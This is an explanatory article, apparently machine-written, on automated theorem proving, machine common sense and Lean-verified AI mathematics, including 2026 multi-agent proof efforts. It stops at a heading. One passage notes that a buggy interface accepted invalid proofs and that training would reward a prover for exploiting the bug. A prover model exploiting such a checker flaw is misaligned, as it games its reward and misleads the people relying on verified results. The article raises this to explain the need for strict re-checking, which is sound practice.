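# Automated theorem proving, common sense, and forecasts of AI capability

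## What do human-level theorem proving and common sense mean for a machine?

Automated theorem proving is the use of a computer to find a proof of a stated theorem without a person supplying the steps. Common sense, as AI researchers use the term, is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, space and time that most adults apply without effort. For decades critics named both as abilities that machine learning might never reach. In 2026 AI helped prove a major theorem, but most models failed a simple test of common sense. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed) that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after several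 independent checking programs had accepted it. Yet earlier in the year, when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, most AI models advised walking, which leaves the car at home. The Indian Express reported a version with a repair shop 50 metres away, in which Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, got the same bad advice from several leading chatbots.

### Proofs and the software that checks them

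A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A simple example, which The Indian Express used in a later article, is that two even numbers always add up to an even number. Sums like 4 + 6 and 10 + 12 illustrate the pattern, but a proof has to cover every case. An even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number. This proof is informal because it is written in ordinary mathematical prose and assumes the reader knows why the 2 can be moved in front of the bracket.

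A formal proof leaves nothing of that kind to the reader. Its author writes it in a language with a fixed grammar and justifies every step by a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A proof assistant is the software in which people write such proofs and which checks each step. Most current AI mathematics uses one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. When Strogatz (2022), in *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard what Lean does, Buzzard's answer came down to two things: it has the rules of mathematics built in, and it catches whatever its user leaves imprecise. A beginner's theorem from Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, with its proof filled in, looks like this:

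`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement comes after the colon and the proof after `:=`. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. If the statement were 2 = 3, Lean would reject the line.

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. Lecture notes from MIT describe it as the only component that anyone has to trust. Everything else, including code from an AI model, counts as "untrusted search" and can propose anything, because the kernel rejects bad proposals. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another. No kernel can check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem that people had in mind. If someone mistakenly defined "even"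 as "a multiple of four", the kernel would accept a valid proof that the sum of two "even" numbers is "even", but the proof would only cover multiples of four.

Formalisation is the translation of an informal statement or proof into a formal one. It used to be very slow. Thomas Hales recalled in October 2026 that formalising his proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, reduces the work by providing more than 266,000 theorems that authors can reuse. Autoformalisation, in which a machine does the translating, is now much faster. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, Claude produced a Lean version of 13 million lines in 11 days. Claude was translating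 a simplified version of a known argument, which is different from finding a new one, but the line between the two is blurry because its agents had to prove about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way.

### The models that look for proofs

Claude and competing systems are language models, neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. After the words "two plus two equals", such a model gives "four" a high probability because "four" follows those words in its training text.

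Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earned a reward. For example, a model might try to solve the same equation a hundred times, and the procedure would strengthen whatever led to the correct root. A reward is checkable if it comes from an automatic test of correctness, and a proof assistant can supply such a reward for any theorem stated in its language.

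Current models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For 17 × 24, it might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408." A longer chain of thought takes more inference compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. A system that drafts a thousand proofs and keeps the one that the kernel accepts uses roughly a thousand times the inference compute of a single draft of the same length, with no change to the model.

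The resources spent on a proof complicate any comparison between machines and people. A contestant in a mathematics competition has a pen and a few hours. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies such as OpenAI use millions of dollars' worth of compute and energy on their proofs. Most claims of "human-level" mathematics concern only the result, which a machine can match at a far higher cost than a person.

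### Four levels of mathematical ability

"Human-level" also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. The lowest of the usual standards is a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems over two days. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six, a gold-medal score. The problems are hard, but each has a solution that the setters know, that is short enough to find in an afternoon, and that needs only school mathematics and some contest techniques.

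A researcher working on an assigned problem has fewer guarantees. A colleague poses a precise question, such as whether a lemma needed for a paper is true, and nobody has written down the answer. Someone in the field would expect to settle it in days or months with known methods, but the statement may be false, and the researcher's task includes noticing this.

Open problems that have defeated the best specialists are a harder test, because people have already tried the obvious methods, sometimes for generations. Success on them is impressive but hard to generalise from, because a system may solve a few famous problems that happen to suit it and fail on the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, answers this worry in remarks reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He points out that people had named the Riemann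 hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. This is a strong reply to the charge of cherry-picking, but it still rests on one problem and on a proof that a specialist helped to steer. By Alpöge's own account, he chose the promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

A mathematician's job also includes choosing questions, inventing definitions, judging which results matter and explaining them to other people. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports the view that producing proofs was never the whole job. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), had argued much the same in a lecture at Caltech in October, six weeks before the Riemann proof. He called open problems "lighthouses", guides for exploring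 the subject, and said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution. Kanjilal (2026), in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, cites William Thurston's earlier view that the measure of success in mathematics is understanding. By that measure the Riemann proof was incomplete when it appeared, because, as fellow Fields medallist James Maynard noted, no person yet fully understood it (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

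A person who can work at one of these levels can usually work at the easier ones too. For example, anyone who settles a famous open problem can almost certainly prove a colleague's lemma. We can't assume the same of machines. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the way AI systems do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, when it isn't obvious which are which. He wrote that human abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. If he is right, a machine's result at one level is weak evidence about its ability at the others, including the easier ones. The later sections therefore name the level that each result tests.

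### What counts as common sense

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an influential early definition of common sense for machines. Under this definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what a person tells it. The program has to reach a wide range of consequences without prompting, but they need not be deep.

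In his worked example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program's premises are that the desk and the car are both at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that he can walk anywhere at home, and that he can drive anywhere in the county once he is in the car. The program should use these premises to derive a plan to walk to the car and then drive to the airport. Each inference is trivial, but it is difficult to supply all the premises, including those that nobody would think to mention. In the car-wash question, the unmentioned premise is that the car has to be at the car wash too. An unstated condition like this that determines the right answer is a hidden constraint.

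For McCarthy, common sense was a kind of theorem proving, and many researchers followed him. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) surveys the long effort to write everyday knowledge as logical statements and draw inferences from them. This approach worked best where the knowledge was already well structured, such as knowledge about time. From the facts that Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, a program can infer that Mozart died first, and nearly all such reasoning about time reduces to small systems of linear inequalities.

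Most everyday knowledge is less tidy, as Davis and Marcus set out to show with silly-sounding questions in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Is Prince William taller than his baby son? Could a polyester shirt go in a salad? If someone sticks a pin into a carrot, which one gets the hole? People use such knowledge whenever they read a sentence, but rarely state it. Davis and Marcus list several obstacles, one of which is that whole domains, such as the everyday understanding of social institutions, had received almost no study. Another is that scenes viewers grasp at once can have a complicated logical structure. To follow the severed horse's head scene in *The Godfather*, a viewer has to see that one man foresaw what another would conclude about the first man's intentions.

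New information can also overturn an everyday conclusion, whereas adding a premise never invalidates a valid proof. Someone who assumes that a bird can fly will change their mind on learning that it is a penguin. Similarly, walking seems the sensible way to travel 50 metres until one learns that the purpose of the trip is to have the car washed.

*AI's hardest problem?*, by Marcus and Davis, defines common sense as "the sort of basic knowledge that we expect ordinary people to possess", for instance that people don't like losing their money. The human standard for common sense is therefore an ordinary adult rather than an expert. The choice of standard also changes how to read a score. A system that solves 90% of a set of olympiad problems is far ahead of nearly everyone alive, but a system that correctly answers 90% of questions like the one about the carrot is behind nearly everyone, and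 its users will get wrong answers to the rest without warning.

### Why critics paired the two

Mathematical proof requires long chains of exact deduction, and everyday reasoning requires broad, unstated knowledge. Critics doubted that learning patterns from data would provide either.

Errors accumulate over a long proof unless something catches them. If a system gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 1,000-step proof without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power 1,000), and a 10,000-step proof about once in 22,000 attempts. Without a check on its work, even a very good text predictor would seem to have no chance at a long argument. But if a kernel checks the work, the system can discard a bad step and try again.

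Davis and Marcus based their case about common sense on examples. In June 2015 they tested Google Translate on the word "working", for which German needs one verb if a person is labouring and another if a device functions. The program chose correctly for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working", since the right German words often occur close together in the texts it had drawn on. When Davis and Marcus put a few more words between subject and verb ("The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working"), the program swapped the verbs. They concluded that it had only a statistical proxy for common sense, which worked in simple cases but failed in more complex ones. This is decent evidence about one program on one day (they called it a moving target), but much weaker evidence about every system that learns from text. A more general worry is that the internet holds comparatively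 little about what happens in the physical world, as The Indian Express notes, and that people seldom write down what everybody knows.

Doubts about machine theorem proving were not quite the same as doubts about machine common sense. A separate proof checker can make up for a machine's unreliable steps in a proof, but no comparable checker exists for everyday advice.

One question is what the systems can do at each level of mathematics and in everyday reasoning. Another is how they came to do it, and whether scale alone was enough, meaning more parameters, data and training compute with no new kind of component or training signal. If scale was not enough, checkable rewards and proof assistants are obvious candidates for what else was needed.

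The remaining question is what this implies for forecasts of when general AI will arrive. General AI means, roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though each forecaster defines it differently. According to Yudkowsky, a week before Alpöge's announcement forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including AI research. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) discusses his question of whether the result is an early warning. The implications for forecasts depend largely on how much intellectual work can be tested as definitely as Lean tests proofs, and on whether AI gets better at the rest anyway.

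## How do machines find and check proofs?

Programs that find proofs are much older than language models. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theory Machine, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs in symbolic logic. For the next half-century most provers were also symbolic, meaning that they applied fixed logical rules written by programmers. These programs could easily generate valid steps, but they were bad at choosing which ones would help complete a proof. Newer systems use a neural network to choose the steps and a separate program to reject invalid ones.

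### Resolution and the combinatorial explosion

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published the resolution principle, the rule of inference behind many later provers. A resolution prover assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. It stores everything as "or" statements, so "if A then B" becomes "not A, or B". When one statement contains P and another contains "not P", the prover can merge the two and drop P and "not P". From "P or Q" and "not P, or R" it gets "Q or R", because Q must be true if P is false and R must be true if P is true.

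Suppose the theorem is "12² is even". The prover starts from three facts and adds the denial of the theorem:

- 12 is a multiple of 4.
- *n* is not a multiple of 4, or *n* is even.
- *n* is not even, or *n*² is even.
- 12² is not even.

With *n* = 12, "12² is not even" cancels "*n*² is even" and leaves "12 is not even". "12 is not even" then cancels "*n* is even" and leaves "12 is not a multiple of 4". But 12 is a multiple of 4, so the prover has found a contradiction and 12² must be even.

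*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a statement in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual objects) follows from the axioms, a fair resolution search will eventually reach the contradiction. If the statement doesn't follow, the search may run forever. Even when it does follow, the search can take a very long time, because the number of paths multiplies at every stage. With 30 possible steps at each of 10 stages, there are 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, paths. A computer that tried a million of them per second would need almost 19 years, and for 20 stages the number of paths is about 3.5 × 10²⁹. This growth is known as the combinatorial explosion. Provers such as E and Vampire slow it down by ordering formulas and deleting redundant ones, but they can't eliminate it.

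Symbolic search still had some successes. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, which used a relative of resolution designed for equations, proved the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of computing. The conjecture, open since the 1930s, was that three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Other successes came from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a given formula. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to produce a proof, about 200 terabytes in size, that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue includes a one-coloured solution of *a*² + *b*² = *c*².

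Both problems suited the method unusually well. The Robbins conjecture involves a handful of symbols and almost no background theory, and the colouring problem reduces to a finite, though enormous, set of cases. In most of mathematics, a proof may draw on any of hundreds of thousands of earlier theorems, and it often needs an object that the statement doesn't mention. For instance, one way to show that there is always a prime larger than *n* is to take the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so that prime factor must be larger than *n*. This is easy to check, but the statement gives no reason to try *n*! + 1 rather than *n*² + 1 or any of endless other expressions.

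For this kind of mathematics, people began using symbolic provers to help with proofs while still planning the argument themselves. Sledgehammer, a tool in the proof assistant Isabelle, picks out facts that look relevant, sends them to outside provers, and tries to rebuild in Isabelle any proof they return.

### A short proof in Lean

In a proof assistant the user chooses the steps and the software keeps track of what remains. In his slides on Lean, de Moura (2025) calls this an interactive game with a "game board". The board is the proof state, a list of what the user may assume and what is still to prove. A move is a tactic, a small program that changes the proof state. This theorem says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true (`∧` means "and"):

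```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

| Tactic | Available afterwards | Still to prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | P and Q are statements | `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` |
| `intro h` | `h`, a proof of `P ∧ Q` | `Q ∧ P` |
| `constructor` | `h` | `Q` and, separately, `P` |
| `exact h.right` | `h` | `P` |
| `exact h.left` | `h` | nothing |

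The tactic `intro h` assumes the "if" part and names it `h`. Then `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals, and each of the last two lines proves one goal using one half of `h`.

As these commands run, they build a proof term, and the kernel checks only that term. Here it amounts to `fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`, a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns a pair with the proof of Q first. Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the theorem. If the user had written the pair in the other order, its type would be `P ∧ Q` instead of `Q ∧ P`, and the kernel would reject it.

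Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for a missing piece of a proof. It lets a user check the rest of an argument before filling the gap, and a finished proof can't contain `sorry`.

Proving a theorem in Lean therefore has clear positions, legal moves and a definite end, just as a board game does. By 2017, neural networks had learned to play Go and chess better than any person.

### Models that propose the steps

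In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced GPT-f, a language model that generated proof steps in Metamath, a proof language much plainer than Lean. The model took the current goal as input and generated several possible next steps. A search program tried them, collected the resulting goals, and ran the model again on those that looked most promising. A proof counted only if the Metamath verifier accepted the whole proof.

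Good suggestions greatly reduce the number of paths a search has to cover. If the right step is always among the model's top three out of 30, a 10-step search has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths instead of about 6 × 10¹⁴. No model is that reliable, but even rough suggestions can make an otherwise infeasible search finish in an afternoon.

Polu and Sutskever also trained GPT-f on the proofs that its search found and the verifier confirmed, so that it would suggest better steps in the next round. Researchers call this loop expert iteration. Each round can let the model prove a few more theorems, and the model can learn from arguments that no person wrote. Jiang and colleagues report that the maintainers of the main Metamath library accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. The theorems were already known, so the contribution is modest, but it shows that the model wasn't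 just reproducing its training data.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes Holophrasm, a Metamath prover that already combined a neural network with tree search, as a precursor to GPT-f. It also stresses an advantage of systems that split a goal into branches and search each one separately. In a proof by induction, for example, one branch shows that a claim holds for the first number, and the other shows that it carries over from each number to the next. Once a prover has settled the easy branch, it can devote the rest of its search to the hard one without proving the easy one again.

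### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applied this loop on a far larger scale. Its designers modelled it on AlphaZero, the company's program for Go, chess and shogi, which improved by playing against itself. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a different theorem each time, and people had written far too few in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to make up the shortage by translating about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model translated each problem several times and in several ways, producing about 80 million formal statements.

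Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right on the first try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof could still train on a mistranslated problem, because it was a precise statement that was either provable or not. The training system randomly assigned the prover to prove or disprove a statement, and faulty translations were often easy to disprove.

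AlphaProof's neural network is small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic that a human author had used there. For any proof state it produces a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. The search then has to balance tactics that look good against tactics that it has barely tried. Leaving out some refinements, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

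*Q* + *c* × π × √*N* / (*n* + 1).

Here *Q* is higher when fewer steps seem to remain after the tactic, π is the probability that the network gives to the tactic, *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic at this point, *n* is the number of times it has tried this one, and *c* sets how much weight exploration gets. For example, when *N* is 100 and π is 20%, the second part of the formula is *c* × 0.2 × 10 = 2*c* if the search has never tried the tactic. If it has tried the tactic nine times, the second part is only 0.2*c*, and the search tries other tactics unless *Q* is high.

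AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score better. If a goal splits into two branches that need three and five more steps, only the five count, which encourages AlphaProof to split problems into pieces of similar difficulty. When several pieces remain, the search favours the one that looks hardest. This makes sense because every piece must be proved, and work on the easy ones is wasted if a hard one fails.

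Lean checked every attempt, and only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data. The system favoured problems that the prover solved on some attempts but not others. It set aside problems that the prover always solved, because the prover could learn nothing more from them, and gave low priority to those it never solved, because they produced no proofs to learn from. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with 100,000 for translating the problems. Hubert and colleagues found that the fully trained network needed far fewer search steps than earlier versions to solve the same share of old olympiad problems. This is good evidence that the network learned which steps to try, and that the results didn't come from longer searches alone.

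For the hardest problems, the researchers trained AlphaProof further on the problem itself. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, including special cases, generalisations and lemmas that might help. Someone stuck on a claim about all whole numbers might similarly try to prove it for even numbers first. AlphaProof then ran its training loop on the variants and the target together until it found a proof. This took two to three days for each of the three problems that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

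Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. When a problem asked for an answer (such as "find all functions with this property"), Gemini guessed hundreds of candidates. AlphaProof had practiced disproving statements, which helped it quickly disprove most of the wrong candidates.

### Why the reward has to be checkable

AlphaProof's training depended on rewards that it couldn't get with an invalid argument. Many language models learn mathematics from a weaker signal, whether their final number matches a known answer. Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64, for example, gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Training that rewards only the right answer would reinforce this method, but Lean would reject the step and the model would get no reward.

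Comparing answers also doesn't work for a statement that nobody has proved or disproved, because there is no known answer to compare against. A proof checker doesn't need one, so training problems can include these statements too.

Software around the kernel can still let errors in. Kripner and Straka found that a program widely used to connect provers to Lean accepted some invalid proofs. Such a bug is worse during training than an occasional wrong result, because training would reward the prover for exploiting it. Kripner and Straka re-checked all of their system's proofs as standalone Lean code. Hubert and colleagues did the same and also made sure that each proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

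When a model is rewarded only at the end of a proof, a proof with one bad line gets no more reward than gibberish. Jiang and colleagues report that some recent work therefore uses Lean to mark which steps of a failed proof were valid and where the first error occurred. This gives the model more information about each failure, although a valid step may still not help prove the theorem.

### Whole proofs, error messages and lemmas

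GPT-f and AlphaProof consult the checker or the proof state as they go. Other provers write a complete proof before submitting it. This seems to throw away useful information. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete draft succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. A system that could test each step as it went would need about 20 tries in total.

That comparison makes step-by-step search look better than it is, since Lean can only confirm that a step is legal, not that it helps. Writing whole proofs also has a big practical advantage. Kripner and Straka point out that any strong language model can do it without special search software or specially prepared data, because it is ordinary text generation. The model can also work through a problem at length in ordinary language before writing any Lean. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question which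 approach is better for the same amount of compute. Their own small step-by-step prover needed less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, but it solves far fewer problems.

The better whole-proof systems revise a failed proof instead of starting over. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model from a group led by Princeton University, can use Lean's error messages to revise its draft. For example, if the draft cites a theorem that doesn't exist in Mathlib, Lean reports an unknown name at that line, and the model can look for the right theorem or prove the fact itself.

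Long theorems also need a plan. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller claims, and its developers used the resulting proofs to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The placeholder `sorry` lets a prover test such a plan before proving the smaller claims. For example, to prove that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every whole number *n*, a prover might propose two lemmas, that 2 divides *n*³ − *n* and that 3 does, and leave both proofs as `sorry`. Lean can then check that the lemmas imply the theorem, which they do because 2 and 3 have no common factor. Lean would reject a plan to show that 12 divides something because 2 and 6 both do (6 itself is a counterexample), which would save the prover the effort of proving useless lemmas.

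Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, combines these ideas. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model that refines its proofs using Lean's feedback, lemmas it has already proved and its own summaries of earlier attempts. Lemmas proved in a failed attempt can therefore be reused in the next one.

Mathematicians had organised their own large formalisations in a similar way. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" for the prime number theorem, a map of every formal statement in the proof and how the statements depend on one another. Volunteers, some of them software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend, would each pick a statement and prove it without having to understand the whole proof. Some of the newest AI provers keep a blueprint of their own and revise it as they work.

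### What repeated attempts can do

A prover that fails can simply try again, and the gains are easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500.

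A correct draft is useful only if someone can find it. Out of 100 drafts with *p* = 1%, about one will be correct, and a mathematician would have to read them all to be sure of finding it. A proof checker does this automatically, but it has to be very reliable because so many of the drafts are wrong. Suppose that a checker passes every correct proof and 5% of the incorrect ones. From 100 drafts it would pass about one correct proof and five incorrect ones, so a proof that it passes has only about a one-in-six chance of being right. To raise that chance above 90%, it would have to pass no more than about one in a thousand incorrect proofs. Human referees and language models asked to grade proofs are unlikely to be that accurate on hard material, but Lean's kernel, as far as anyone can tell, comfortably meets this standard.

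Repeated attempts also produce training data. When a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a theorem, 100 attempts will probably yield at least one proof to train on. If that training raises the success rate to 5%, the chance of at least one proof in the next 100 attempts is 99.4%.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, while attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. A model that averages a 1% success rate over 100 theorems might have a small chance of proving each one, in which case repeated attempts help a lot. It might also prove one theorem every time and never prove the other 99, in which case repetition doesn't help at all. When *p* is practically zero, the system has to raise it, which it can do by training on variants, finding a useful lemma, or keeping track of why earlier attempts failed.

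### Many agents, one checker

In 2026 the leading laboratories largely stopped searching for hard proofs in Lean. A general language model now works out the mathematics in ordinary language, often with many copies running in parallel, and a formal proof comes at the end.

Formal search can be slow where Lean's library has gaps. In Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), the mathematician Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science compared AlphaProof with Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that reasons in prose. Deep Think can cite a known theorem, as a mathematician would, while AlphaProof has to prove the theorem if it isn't in Lean's library. Oum expected this disadvantage to shrink as the library grows.

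General models are also better than formal provers at working out what is true. Liu and colleagues found that, on some competition problems, strong general models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time, while formal provers that had to find the answer as well as prove it solved fewer than 10%. In their own system, a general model solves the problem in prose, checks its solution and corrects any mistakes it finds, and then puts its answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove that statement. If the answer is wrong, the statement is false and can't be proved, so the error only wastes compute.

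Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a larger effort. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. On a second try, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model with separate tasks. Two developed the main argument, 13 gave them ideas, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the work, and two helped write the paper. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie on the line, up from 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis. The staff member mostly contributed encouragement such as "keep going".

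The subagents guided most of this search without a proof checker, using quicker tests, such as thousands of numerical comparisons with known zeros, and refereeing one another's arguments. A numerical test can't prove a claim about infinitely many zeros, but it can refute a false one within seconds. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens*, a commentary on the published material, adds that the second attempt began with a list of 106 partly successful ideas from the first, with notes on where each had got stuck. One leftover result filled a gap in a different argument 12 hours later. The search was therefore quite unlike 650 independent draws from the formula above. The commentary also notes that a reviewing subagent caught a real error in the draft, but that all the reviewers belonged to the same model family and might share its blind spots. The Lean version that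 Claude later wrote with another staff member is a stronger safeguard, because Lean's kernel doesn't share those blind spots.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents took part. According to OpenAI, its staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights and passed them between the groups. The agents reached a proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

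OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the Navier–Stokes problem, some 4,000 times as many as the 31 million in Anthropic's August project. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the "millions of dollars" that company executives mentioned to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

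It is hard to tell how much the division of labour itself contributed, because using more agents also means more attempts and more compute. Jiang and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons that hold the budget fixed, but neither company has published one for these projects. OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained model partway through, which makes it harder to separate the effect of how the agents were organised from that of the model. These are also the companies' own accounts of their successes, so readers can't tell from them how often the same method fails.

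The checking is easier to assess because outsiders can repeat it. Levent Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and the Lean code fills 175,187 files. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. The verifiers first confirmed that every file compiled. They then compared the final theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and checked that the proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Without that last check, someone could "prove" the hypothesis by adding it as an axiom.

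The verifiers ran the independent checkers on a bare export of the proof to keep out any malicious code in the original files. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, con-leche accepted the proof in a little over three minutes, and another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes.

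## How do machine provers score against mathematicians on set tests?

In a set test, the people who choose the problems already know the answers, so they can mark a machine's work and compare it with a person's. These tests range from school contests to unpublished research.

### Contest problems in Lean

One long-standing test for provers, miniF2F, has 488 problems, many of them from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the school contests that lead up to it. Each problem is a formal statement that the prover must prove, and a proof assistant checks every proof. In 2025 ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of the problems, so miniF2F no longer distinguishes between the best provers.

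PutnamBench uses more than 600 problems from past papers of the Putnam competition, a six-hour exam of 12 problems for university students in the United States and Canada. A typical contestant often scores only a point or two out of 120. In December 2025 ByteDance reported that a newer version, Seed-Prover 1.5, had solved 88% of PutnamBench. But solutions to old Putnam papers have been online for decades, and language models have probably been trained on most of them. A high score may partly measure how well a model can translate a memorized proof into Lean.

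The Putnam exam of December 2025 was a cleaner test because its solutions didn't exist when the developers trained their models. Students had only six hours for the 12 problems. ByteDance reported solving 11 in nine hours, and Axiom, a start-up, reported solving all 12, some after the exam time had run out. Neither system was an official entrant, but that matters less than usual because Lean checked the proofs.

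### The Olympiad

Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and a separate geometry system in the 2024 Olympiad. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, two mathematicians with long experience of the contest, marked the results. The systems solved four problems completely, earning 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. According to Dong-A Ilbo, only five of the 609 contestants solved the hardest of the four. But AlphaProof took days over each problem, while the contestants had nine hours in total.

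A year later, Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 points, working in prose and within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI claims the same score for one of its general-purpose models in *First Proof submissions*, but the graders were former medallists whom OpenAI had recruited. Who grades a prose proof matters a lot, because no proof assistant's kernel checks it. OpenAI's claim is plausible because the score matches Google's and the company published the proofs. The cut-off for a gold medal was exactly 35, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached it.

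### FrontierMath

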